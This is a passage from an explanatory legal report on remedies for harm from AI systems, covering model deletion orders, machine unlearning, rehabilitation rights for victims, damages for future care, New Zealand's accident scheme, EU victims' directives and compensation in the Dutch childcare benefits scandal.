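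Money is often the main constraint. Stephenson said her commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years. She told the committee that the commission's powers under equality law were less of a problem than its capacity. It can support a few important cases, such as the Uber Eats driver's, but not everyone with a similar complaint.

An ombudsman, an official who resolves complaints without a court, may suit the mortgage applicant better. In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers and decides cases by what is fair and reasonable, which can go beyond what the law requires. It can tell a bank to correct a credit file, reconsider an application or pay compensation, and the bank must comply if the customer accepts the decision. But it does not usually replace a lender's commercial judgment with its own, so it is more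 likely to help if the applicant's file wrongly lists a debt than if the lender scored accurate information cautiously.

The mother would have a weaker ombudsman, because the UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman, which handles complaints about government departments, can only recommend a remedy. In March 2024 it recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 for women whom the government had not properly informed about a rise in their pension age. That December the government apologised for its delay in writing to them but refused to pay.

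## Can a remedy change or delete the system itself?

Courts and regulators can order a company to change an AI system, stop using it or delete it. These orders mostly protect people the system has not yet assessed, because its past decisions usually stand until someone reopens them.

Suppose a landlord refuses a woman an apartment after a tenant-screening program gives her a low score. The main measures aimed at the program would affect her differently:

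| Measure | What changes | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an input and decide again | Her file and possibly the decision | The apartment, if it is still free and the new decision favours her |
| Suspend the program | The landlord chooses tenants by other means for a time | Nothing, unless she applies again |
| Retrain the model on better data | Later scores | Nothing, unless someone scores her application again |
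| Remove her data from the model | What the model might reveal about her | More privacy, but probably the same score |
| Delete the model | Nobody receives a score from it | Nothing, unless someone reopens the refusal |

Only the correction deals with her application directly, and it helps only if false information, such as a record of a stranger's eviction, lowered her score. The other measures are mainly guarantees of non-repetition. Removing her data would hardly affect her score, because such a model learns from the records of a great many past tenants, which may not include hers.

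### Deletion orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, used to let companies keep models built with improperly obtained data. It required them only to delete the data and sometimes to pay a fine (Goland, 2024, *Algorithmic Disgorgement*). In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, to delete both the data and any algorithms derived from it. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, the older remedy of making a wrongdoer give up its profits.

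The next such order concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition and had kept photos it had promised to delete. In a 2021 settlement, the company neither admitted nor denied this, but agreed to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so. In *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021), Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms built with it.

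In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had allegedly collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW had to delete any model developed even partly with that data and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC required the models' deletion even though algorithms were not at issue in the case.

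The FTC's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, was different because it responded to how the company used its system. Rite Aid's face-recognition software had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused some of them. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the order banned face recognition in the company's stores for five years and gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the images and every model derived from them. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the data to delete their models. The order gave no money to the customers whom staff had wrongly accused.

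*AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (Kaminski, 2025) lists further deletion orders against the doorbell-camera company Ring, the education company Edmodo and the antivirus company Avast. Ring and Avast also had to pay for refunds, so a regulator can combine deletion with compensation. The list ends in 2024. The FTC has since come under new leadership, and in December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing company, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. That order did not require model deletion, but the reversal suggests the agency has become less willing to restrict AI companies.

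Courts have had few chances to rule on model deletion. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use one of its main legal powers to make companies hand over money. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion survives this ruling because it governs future conduct and takes no money. Others want to use the remedy more widely. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Dinçer, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes it among non-monetary remedies for harm from social media and chatbots.

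### What European authorities can order

European data protection authorities can also order a company to erase a model. *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, explains when they might do so. If a company trained a model on personal data without a legal basis, the authority can fine it, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to erase the part of the training data it used unlawfully. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both.

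Any such order must be proportionate. The authority can consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It can also consider that the company could retrain the model instead.

A landlord who buys a screening model should check whether its developer trained it lawfully, and cannot claim not to have known if a court or authority has already found that the training was unlawful. However, the EDPB considers that if the developer can demonstrate that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The authority can still act against the original training, and the GDPR would still cover the applicant's data whenever the model is used to score her.

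Authorities have often restricted a system's use without ordering anyone to delete it. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about a month later, after giving people more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, but the Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

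Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to court in August 2024 to stop the social network X from training its Grok model on certain posts by European users, and X agreed to stop. The DPC then opened a formal inquiry into X's use of personal data for AI training, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 2025, the DPC also fined a government department €550,000 over its facial matching software and ordered it to stop the matching within nine months unless it could identify a valid legal basis.

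Deletion orders are harder to enforce against a company abroad. Clearview AI, an American company, collected photos from the web for a face search engine. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million, and the French and Greek authorities ordered it to delete the data, according to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement*. In 2023 France imposed a further €5.2 million penalty because Clearview had not shown that it complied.

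### Why one person's data is hard to remove

A trained model doesn't store each person's data in a separate entry that an engineer could delete. Each training example can slightly change a large share of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and later examples change the same numbers again. In a language model, this spreads the influence of one person's data across many layers, as *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) explains.

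The most reliable solution is to retrain the model without that person's data, which is extremely expensive for a large language model. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheaper design, in which a company trains several smaller models on separate parts of the data and averages their results, so it can later drop the one model that used the person's data. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes recording the training process so precisely that a company can replay the relevant part without the deleted data. Both methods require the company to prepare before anyone asks for deletion.

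Other methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the finished model. *SoK* (2025), a review of these methods for language models, distinguishes those that try to remove knowledge from those that only change the model's behaviour. The difference matters to someone whom a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime, because the claim may resurface if the developer has only suppressed it.

In a 2025 paper, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested whether compressing a model, by storing its parameters less precisely, undoes unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's general abilities, the model retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% afterwards. Companies routinely compress models to save memory, so the failure could occur in ordinary use.

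Unlearning can also weaken other people's privacy, according to 2022 research cited in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025). It is difficult to prove that a company has removed the data, and *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) raises the question of what evidence could satisfy users, auditors or regulators. France's data protection authority is helping to develop PANAME, a tool that tests whether someone can extract personal data from a model, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026) reports. Passing such a test is useful evidence of removal, but a different test might still find the data.

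These difficulties are greatest for large language models. A tenant-screening company may use a much smaller model that it can retrain in hours, so cost would be a weak reason for it to refuse.

### When deletion suits the harm

The law professor Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that regulators have used one name for two remedies. According to Kaminski, Lee distinguishes deletion based on how a company obtained its data, as with Everalbum, from deletion based on what the system does to people, as with Rite Aid. The first is meant to take away what the company gained by wrongdoing. The second resembles a product recall, which requires a pattern of dangerous defects but no proof that the company behaved badly.

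Product recalls also offer milder options. A regulator can begin with a warning label or a minor repair, and halt sales and require refunds only if the danger justifies it. Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss comparable options for AI, including court orders, further training and corrections to a model's output. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) found that many owners of harmful algorithms tried to repair them before abandoning them.

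Lee's main practical objection to deletion is that it can harm other businesses in the supply chain more than the offender. If a landlord misuses a score built on a general model, deleting that model may barely affect the landlord but harm hundreds of unrelated businesses that rely on it. She accepts that deletion can be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm great, but thinks many cases will not meet this standard.

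In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) also argues that deletion can be disproportionate. He criticises what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company loses a whole model because some of its training data was unlawful. He would consider how much of the model's value came from that data, how culpable the company was, the hardship to each side and the alternatives to deletion. He thinks deletion would probably be disproportionate in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. Kaminski replies that courts would struggle to value the unlawful data, and avoiding such calculations is one of deletion's main advantages.

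On the other side, *Position* (2026) makes a good argument that a company that has to delete only its source files keeps the abilities it gained from them and has a reason to break the rules again. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of books, but the settlement did not require it to delete any models. A large enough payment may deter companies just as well, and unlike deletion, it can compensate the people they wronged.

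In *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, Straub (2023) proposes opening improperly built algorithms or data to the public instead of destroying them. This might work for a harmless model, but publishing a model like Everalbum's could spread the privacy violation.

Lee's distinction is the most useful of these ideas for the woman who lost the apartment, because it focuses on what went wrong. If a stranger's eviction lowered her score, the model may have worked as designed, and correcting her file would do more for her than deleting the model. If the model systematically marks down people who receive housing benefits, a recall would protect later applicants. If the developer collected the training data illegally but the model scored her accurately, deleting it would punish the developer but give her no reason to challenge the refusal.

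### Reopening the refusal

A landlord refused to rent an apartment to Mary Louis, a Massachusetts woman with a housing voucher (a public rent subsidy), because of a score from the screening company SafeRent. She sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result, according to Fortune (2024). She eventually found a home that cost $200 a month more.

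Louis and other applicants sued. In 2024 SafeRent agreed to pay more than $2.2 million and to stop showing its scores for applicants with vouchers. The change protected later applicants, but the settlement did not give Louis the apartment.

A lost home can be hard to restore once someone else has rented it. A US court can order a landlord to offer an apartment to a victim of housing discrimination, but under the Fair Housing Act it cannot displace a new tenant who signed a lease before the order without knowing about the case. The victim may then have to accept a comparable apartment or compensation for higher rent. An order within days that temporarily stops the landlord from renting out the apartment could help her more than a deletion order two years later.

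Public agencies can reopen decisions more easily because they usually keep files and still deal with the people concerned. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) explains that when a US agency has used AI unlawfully, a court can cancel the resulting decisions, or send them back and leave them in force while the agency reconsiders. Cancelling every decision could disrupt payments to people whom the system treated correctly, but it may be necessary if the system systematically denied benefits to eligible people. Even reaching that stage takes a lot of money and time. Idaho's Medicaid programme had used a flawed formula to set disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to obtain a settlement.

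Deleting a model can make it harder to reopen its past decisions. Finding everyone whom a screening model wrongly refused may require running old applications through both the original model and a corrected one. That comparison may be impossible if the company has deleted the original and its records. A court could order the company to give a sealed copy to an independent expert, identify and notify the people affected, and only then delete the model. The expert would have to keep personal data for longer, so the court should set a firm end date.

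Errors can also remain in other companies' files. According to the EDPB, the GDPR's duty to tell recipients about a correction or erasure may require a developer to notify the companies that use its model.

American law requires more of the applicant. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also covers tenant-screening reports, she can ask the screening company to notify landlords she names that it has deleted a false entry, if they received her report in the previous six months. Those landlords do not have to reconsider her. If she discovers the stranger's eviction in her report eight months after five landlords refused her, the company has no duty under that rule to notify any of them. A regulator could require the company, in a settlement with it, to send corrections to every recipient, much as the FTC required Rite Aid to contact the companies that had received its data.

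## Which laws already provide rehabilitation, and how far do they go?

People made ill by an AI system still need treatment after the system is retrained or deleted. Several laws give injured people care, or the money to buy it, but they were written for cases of torture, child abuse, accidents and crime. The most generous of these laws is the hardest to use for an injury caused by AI.

| Law | Trigger | Services | Duration | Payer | Could an AI injury qualify? |
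|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture, Article 14 | Torture or ill-treatment involving officials | Medical, psychological, legal and social help, job training | As long as recovery takes | The state | Very rarely |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child, Article 39 | Neglect, exploitation or abuse of a child, torture or war | Physical and psychological recovery, social reintegration | No fixed period | The state | Sexual deepfakes of a child, yes; harm from a chatbot, uncertain |
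| Damages for personal injury | An injury for which someone is liable | Money for care | Estimated in advance, or regular payments | The defendant or its insurer | Yes, with proof of liability |
| New Zealand's accident scheme | An accident, an injury from medical treatment, or certain mental injuries | Treatment, help with daily life, return to work | As long as practicable, with some limits | Levies and taxes | Most physical injuries, few purely mental ones |
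| EU directives on crime victims | A crime | Counselling or a referral, practical help | As long as necessary, within the national health system | Mainly the state | Sexual deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud |

### Victims of torture

Article 14 of the UN Convention against Torture gives torture victims an enforceable right to compensation, "including the means for as full rehabilitation as possible". In its 2012 general comment, the UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the treaty, defines rehabilitation as restoring a person's abilities or helping them learn new skills that their changed circumstances require. The Committee says the state should assess each victim's needs and then offer a suitable mix of treatment, social services, family support, education and job training.

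Victims should get these services soon after an independent medical assessment, and they should not have to go to court first. The duty calls for a long-term approach, so emergency care in the first weeks does not fulfil it. The Committee also rejects time limits on claims, because the effects of torture can worsen over the years.

A shortage of money does not excuse a state from this duty. The Committee holds that the duty "does not refer to the available resources of States parties" and that states may not postpone it. On this reading, "as possible" refers to how far the victim can recover, not to what the state can afford. The right to health in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is weaker in this respect, because states may realise it gradually, as their resources allow.

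The Committee counts affected close relatives and dependants as victims, along with people harmed while trying to help. Robert Williams's daughters watched Detroit police arrest him on a false face-recognition match. If his treatment had amounted to torture or ill-treatment, they could have claimed rehabilitation as victims.

The Committee's interpretation does not formally bind states, and part of it is open to dispute. Article 14 mentions only torture, but the Committee also applies it to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The treaty's article on such treatment lists four other articles that apply to it and omits Article 14, although the words "in particular" before the list suggest that it may not be exhaustive. Enforcement is also weak. The Committee asks states to report their rehabilitation budgets and how many victims received suitable services, but it cannot make them spend more.

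Very few AI injuries would meet the treaty's conditions. Torture means severe pain or suffering inflicted intentionally, for a purpose such as punishment or coercion, with a public official's involvement. Ill-treatment requires less, but there must still be serious suffering and an official's involvement. Keeping prisoners in isolation for months because a risk-scoring program recommended it might qualify, since the conditions apply to the treatment regardless of the tool that led to it. Wrongly stopping a mother's childcare benefit, as the welfare agency did, almost certainly would not.

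A state can also owe redress for abuse by private parties if officials knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that it was happening and did not take proper steps against it. The man whose delusions a chatbot reinforced would have to show that its replies counted as ill-treatment under the treaty, which would be very hard to argue.

### Children

Article 39 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to take all appropriate measures to promote the recovery and social reintegration of children who have suffered neglect, exploitation, abuse, torture or armed conflict. The duty applies even if no official was involved in the harm, so it covers much more private conduct than the torture treaty does. But a duty to "promote" recovery leaves governments more freedom than a duty to ensure an enforceable right. The United States has never ratified the convention, so it would not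 have helped the American families who sued Character.AI and OpenAI.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the convention, explained how the convention applies to technology, expressly including artificial intelligence, in its *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children’s rights*. The Committee wants states to have a system for identifying child victims and giving them therapy, follow-up care and help returning to ordinary life. In its view, reparation may also require an apology, the removal of unlawful content or access to psychological recovery services.

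A sexual deepfake of a child is plainly exploitation or abuse. The case of the teenager who developed a psychiatric illness after months of talking to a chatbot is less certain, but parts of the general comment support her. The Committee says states should protect children from digital risks, including the promotion of suicide and other life-threatening activities. It also recognises that a business can contribute to violence against children through the way it designs and operates its services, without directly committing the harmful act.

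The government could argue that Article 39 covers only certain wrongs. "Abuse" suggests a person who mistreats the child, and perhaps nobody at the chatbot company knew she existed. "Neglect" does not require intent, but it usually describes a failure by someone responsible for the child's care. The Committee did not discuss the point when it wrote in 2021, before chatbots of this kind had many young users.

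The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child also warned that children may have to disclose private online activity to get a remedy, and may fear how their friends will react. In the teenager's case, the evidence would be months of intimate conversations. The Committee recommends free and confidential complaint procedures and wants states to allow group claims. It also asks states to consider measures covering companies' activities abroad, if the state has a reasonable link to the conduct.

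### Future care in damages

Courts in personal injury cases can award money for future care, which can pay for much the same services. Future care is a "head of loss", meaning a category of loss that a court can compensate. The injured person must first establish liability, for example by proving that a product was defective. Countries differ in how they calculate and pay the award.

French courts use the Dintilhac list, which a working group under the judge Jean-Pierre Dintilhac drew up in 2005. It has become the standard way to itemise a claim, though it is not legislation. It has separate headings for future health costs, help from another person, an adapted home, lost future earnings, and damage to a career, which can include the cost of retraining. Another heading covers lost schooling or training, and could apply to a teenager who had to leave school. An injured person can claim the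 cost of daily help even if a relative provides it for free, and can bring a new claim for any later deterioration.

Under section 843 of the German Civil Code, someone whose injury reduces their earning capacity or increases their needs normally receives regular payments. Increased needs include lasting costs such as nursing care or continuing treatment. The person can demand a lump sum only for a compelling reason, although many people agree to one in a settlement with the insurer. Either side can later ask the court to change the payments if circumstances have changed substantially. This comes closer to rehabilitation than a single award, because the amount can change as the person recovers.

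American lawyers call the specialist's priced list of future treatment a life-care plan. The planner, often a nurse or rehabilitation counsellor, works from the medical records and consults the treating doctors. An economist then converts the list into a sum in today's money. The defendant typically hires its own experts, who may propose fewer sessions or a faster recovery, and the jury chooses one version or settles on something in between.

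#### Ten years of therapy as a lump sum

Suppose the man whose delusions a chatbot reinforced wins his case and needs weekly therapy for ten years. Fifty sessions a year at €100 each cost €5,000 a year, or €50,000 in total. A court that awards a lump sum will usually give him less than that, because he can invest the money until he needs it. The discount rate is the yearly return the court expects him to earn, in this example after subtracting the rise in therapy fees.

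At a rate of 2%, he needs only €4,902 today to pay for the first year's therapy at the end of that year, because €4,902 will have grown to €5,000 by then. For the tenth year he needs only €4,102. The formula for all the years together is:

lump sum = yearly cost × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ r

Here r is the discount rate and n is the number of years. With €5,000, 2% and ten years, the result is €44,913. Other rates give these sums:

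| Discount rate | Lump sum for ten years |
|---|---|
| −1% (fees rise faster than the investment grows) | €52,864 |
| 0% | €50,000 |
| 0.5% | €48,652 |
| 2% | €44,913 |
| 4% | €40,554 |

Lawyers often dispute the discount rate. In England and Wales, the government sets the rate for nearly all cases, and it has been 0.5% since January 2025. The US Supreme Court indicated in a 1983 case on lost earnings that a rate between 1% and 3% after inflation would be acceptable.

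A wrong guess about the length of the illness matters far more. If the man recovers after three years, he will have received about €30,000 more than his therapy required. If he needs twenty years of therapy, the award will be about €37,000 too small, even at the same 2% rate. Psychiatric illnesses are hard to predict, so regular payments that a court can adjust seem better suited to this kind of injury. But they tie him to the company or its insurer for years, and they work only if one of them can still pay.

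### New Zealand's accident scheme

In New Zealand, someone with a covered injury can get rehabilitation without suing anyone or proving fault. A royal commission recommended such a scheme in 1967, with "complete rehabilitation" as one of its five principles. The scheme began in 1974. A public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), runs it with money from taxes and from levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners.

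New Zealand's *Accident Compensation Act 2001* makes rehabilitation the main focus of the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) after an injury. Rehabilitation consists of treatment, social rehabilitation (help with living independently) and vocational rehabilitation (help with returning to work). An individual plan should restore the person's health, independence and participation "to the maximum practicable extent". According to *ACC entitlements*, a guide from Community Law's network of free legal advice centres, people can also apply for lost wages, a lump sum for permanent impairment, and support for the family after a death. The scheme normally replaces 80% of earnings and limits vocational rehabilitation to three years.

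The word "practicable" makes this right weaker than the one for torture victims. The corporation has to weigh the expected results against costs, cost-effectiveness and the other forms of rehabilitation available, whereas the UN Committee against Torture does not let states use a lack of resources as an excuse. But rehabilitation is much easier to obtain in New Zealand, because a person applies to an office that handles such claims every day.

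Many physical injuries from AI systems would qualify. If a car hits a pedestrian because its driver-assistance software failed, the scheme covers the pedestrian even if no one can explain the failure. It also covers injuries from medical treatment, which New Zealand law defines to include a diagnosis, a failure to treat someone in time, and the failure of a device or tool. A patient whose cancer spread because a diagnostic program missed it would therefore have a good claim for the harm the delay caused.

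The rules exclude an injury that the underlying illness wholly or substantially caused, so such a patient would still have to separate the effects of the delay from those of the cancer. They also exclude an injury due solely to a decision about allocating resources. If a program put a patient low on the waiting list for a scan because scanners were scarce, the corporation might refuse the claim on that ground.

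#### Limits on mental injury

The scheme is much less generous with mental injury, which the Act defines as a clinically significant behavioural, cognitive or psychological dysfunction. A diagnosis alone does not qualify someone for cover. Community Law's *Mental injuries* explains that the scheme covers mental conditions that result from rape or sexual abuse, and those that result from a covered physical injury, such as depression after an injury that restricts movement.

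Under the rule on sexual abuse, as quoted in *Accident Compensation Corporation v D* (2023), the cause must be "an act performed by another person" that fits the description of a listed offence. A chatbot is not a person, so its replies would not count by themselves. The victim of a sexual deepfake could qualify only if the offender's act matches a listed offence.

A separate rule covers mental injury from a traumatic event at work, but only if the worker experienced the event directly. Someone who becomes ill after months of reviewing violent videos to train an AI system would probably not qualify, since watching an event on a screen does not count as experiencing it directly. The scheme's rules on gradual injury at work do not help either, because they exclude injury related to non-physical stress.

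The man whose delusions a chatbot reinforced would therefore probably get nothing from the scheme if he had no physical injury. He could still sue the company, because New Zealand law bars lawsuits for compensation only where the scheme covers the injury. The scheme covers the pedestrian's injury, so the pedestrian gives up the right to sue for compensation in exchange for quick help, but can still seek punitive damages, which courts award only for outrageous conduct.

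### Victims of crime in the EU

Crime victims in the EU can get support before anyone has identified or convicted the offender. Online offenders are often anonymous, so this makes criminal law a useful route to care when someone has used an AI tool to commit an offence.

#### Sexual deepfakes

Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to make sexual deepfakes a crime (European Parliament and Council, 2024). The offence is producing or altering material so that someone appears to take part in sexually explicit activity, and then making it accessible to the public without that person's consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Someone who makes such an image and keeps it does not commit this offence, but threatening to publish it to coerce the victim is a crime.

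A victim can use specialist support services without making a formal complaint. The services must help her document the crime, explain how to get the images removed, and advise her on practical problems such as housing, childcare and keeping her job. Member states have to fund these services adequately, including those that charities run, and keep them available for "an appropriate time" after any criminal proceedings.

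Much of the specialist support for adults consists of information and referrals. A woman who has panic attacks after a deepfake of her spreads at work can expect the service to tell her about trauma counselling and, where appropriate, refer her to it, but the service does not have to provide the counselling itself. Children are entitled to more, because member states must provide them with medical care and psychological and educational support suited to their age.

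Victims must also be able to claim full compensation from the offender, which could include the cost of therapy. The directive entered into force on 13 June 2024 (EUbusiness, *EU law to combat violence against women enters into force*, 2024), and member states have until 14 June 2027 to write it into national law.

#### The revised Victims' Rights Directive

EU legislators strengthened the rules for all crime victims in 2026. The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2012/29/EU* (2026) requires support services to offer psychological support or, if they have none available, a referral. If an individual assessment identifies a special need, additional psychological support must be available "for as long as necessary".

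The phrase "for as long as necessary" is the closest that general EU law comes to an open-ended right to rehabilitation. Lawmakers qualified it by requiring the support to accord with the national health or social system that governs access to such care. A country that limits everyone to 20 sessions of publicly funded therapy could argue that the same limit applies to crime victims. A victim could reply that "for as long as necessary" would then add very little. Courts will probably have to decide how much weight to give each part of the sentence.

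The assessment is a useful model. Trained people must begin it as early as possible, involve the victim closely, and review it as the victim's needs change. A lump sum cannot be adjusted in this way. Relatives can also get specialist support, depending on their needs and on how much harm they suffered because of the crime. For children, several services must work together, and member states must consider putting those services in the same building.

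The offender remains responsible for compensation. Member states may choose to advance the money if the offender does not pay, but this option covers only victims of a "violent intentional crime". The victim of a deepfake may therefore get counselling from the state but no advance on her damages.

The Council adopted the revised directive on 8 June 2026 (European Judicial Network, *Revised Victims’ Rights Directive adopted*, 2026). It was published on 30 June, with entry into force 20 days later (EMN Belgium, *The new Directive on the rights, support and protection of victims*, 2026). Member states therefore have until July 2028 to comply with most of it. It does not apply to Denmark.

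#### AI injuries without an obvious crime

These rules cover all crimes, so they also protect someone who loses her savings to a fraudster using an AI copy of her son's voice. Under the original 2012 directive, harm includes both economic loss and emotional harm.

Negligently causing bodily injury can also be a crime, as it is in Germany. The pedestrian could qualify for support there if a driver or engineer was criminally negligent, even if prosecutors never establish which of them it was. The man with the delusions might try the same argument, but he would have to link his illness to a particular failure by people at the company, which is about as hard as proving his civil claim. The mother whose benefit the agency stopped would normally have no crime to report, and so no right to this support for her depression.

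## What did governments provide after automated systems harmed thousands?

The invented mother who lost her childcare benefit to a false fraud flag resembles tens of thousands of real parents in the Netherlands. Dutch courts sided with the tax authority for years, so parliament eventually passed a law that gives these parents money, debt relief and practical help. Australia, Michigan and Britain also had to compensate people whom computer systems had wrongly flagged as owing money, almost entirely in cash.

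Of the four systems, only the Dutch one used machine learning. The Australian and Michigan systems applied fixed rules, and the British one was ordinary accounting software. The victims' needs afterwards did not depend much on the technology.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

#### How the debts arose

The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority pays working parents part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model was trained on earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and it scored each new application for the risk that it was incorrect. For some years, one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores but were not told why those applications had scored high.

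A high score only led to a check, and the recovery rules caused most of the harm. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs. If a mother could not prove that she had paid the last €500 of her share, the office could reclaim the whole year's benefit, perhaps €12,000. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The office also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and it refused affordable repayment plans to parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence.

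Families lost jobs, homes and savings. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later.

Parents can get compensation without showing that the model selected them, because eligibility under the recovery scheme depends on how the office treated them.

#### The €30,000 payment

In December 2020 the Dutch government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. Palmen (2026), the state secretary in charge of the recovery operation, reports in *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* that 69,577 parents applied and that the recovery agency had recognised 43,753 of them as victims by the end of 2025. Nearly all of those recognised had received the €30,000.

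Parents go through a quick check and then a full assessment, in which a personal case handler records the parent's own account, explains what the office did in each year and, if the parent is a victim, apologises on the government's behalf. The agency refunds the lost benefit and adds 25% of that amount for material damage and €500 for every half-year that the problems lasted. If the office wrongly reclaimed €8,000 and the problems lasted ten years, the parent gets back €8,000, plus €2,000 for material damage and €10,000 for the duration. That makes €20,000 before interest, so the agency raises it to €30,000.

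About 60% of victims received the minimum. The average was about €40,400, and almost 1,900 parents received more than €90,000.

According to the government's answers to parliament's finance committee (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026), the quick check failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later found to be victims. That is about a third of all recognised victims.

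Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources in the compensation operation said that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received €30,000 or more. That comes to at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry is not reclaiming the money.

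#### Actual damage

A parent who lost a house or a career may have lost far more than €30,000, and can apply for additional compensation. Parents now have two main ways to apply. They can tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which works out a sum from it, or they can list their losses themselves on MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), a government website. Both use the same framework of standard amounts. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) also describes an individual calculation for complex cases.

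About two-thirds of the 1,411 settlements that SGH had reached after its pilot phase added more than €60,000 to the earlier compensation, and 319 added more than €100,000.

The foundation has been very slow, however. The 2025 budget allowed for 14,000 settlements through SGH, but the foundation completed just over 1,300. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had applied for additional compensation through all routes, and about 3,300 had completed the process.

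Four out of five parents still choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), although MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month and SGH takes three times as long. In some regions parents also have to wait before SGH starts on their case. Moinat's parliamentary question, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), puts that wait at 180 days, citing the newspaper Trouw. Parents may choose SGH because they want someone to listen to them and would rather not deal with the government that harmed them.

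#### Debt relief

Without debt relief, much of the compensation would have gone to creditors. The government therefore cancelled about €1.06 billion in tax debts, student loans and other debts that victims and their partners owed to public bodies. It also paid €215.8 million to private creditors on behalf of 15,502 parents.

The scheme pays only the arrears on private debts, unless the creditor was already entitled to demand the whole loan. It also excludes most informal loans. A mother who borrowed €5,000 from her sister to pay the tax office gets no help with that debt unless a notary or court recorded it. She can still claim for the losses that made her borrow.

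#### Children and former partners

Children of victims receive up to €10,000, depending on their age, without having to prove damage. By the end of 2025, the agency had paid 115,368 of the 122,715 eligible children it knew of. Former partners who meet the criteria receive €10,000.

The government's position has been that compensation for further losses goes through the parent, on behalf of the whole family. If a daughter borrowed money to study because her mother had lost her income, the mother can claim the lost income and then choose whether to help repay the loan. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a parliamentary question by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), reports that a court in The Hague has now questioned this approach, in a ruling published on 25 November 2026 that holds the state liable for the damage one victim's children suffered. If higher courts agree, many of the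 other affected children may have claims of their own.

The authorities also placed more than 1,600 children of victims in care between 2015 and 2021, according to Statistics Netherlands. The agency later found that victims had not faced child protection measures more often than comparable families, so the number of placements the scandal caused is disputed.

In 2022 the government set up a support team for these families and offered free legal help. The team gives parents and children an independent adviser who can help them restore contact, get their files and deal with child protection agencies. The team cannot return a child, because only the agencies and the family courts can change a placement. After several years, a child may also have settled with a foster family. For these parents, restitution may no longer be possible, and the €30,000 does little to make up for that.

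#### Municipal "broad support"

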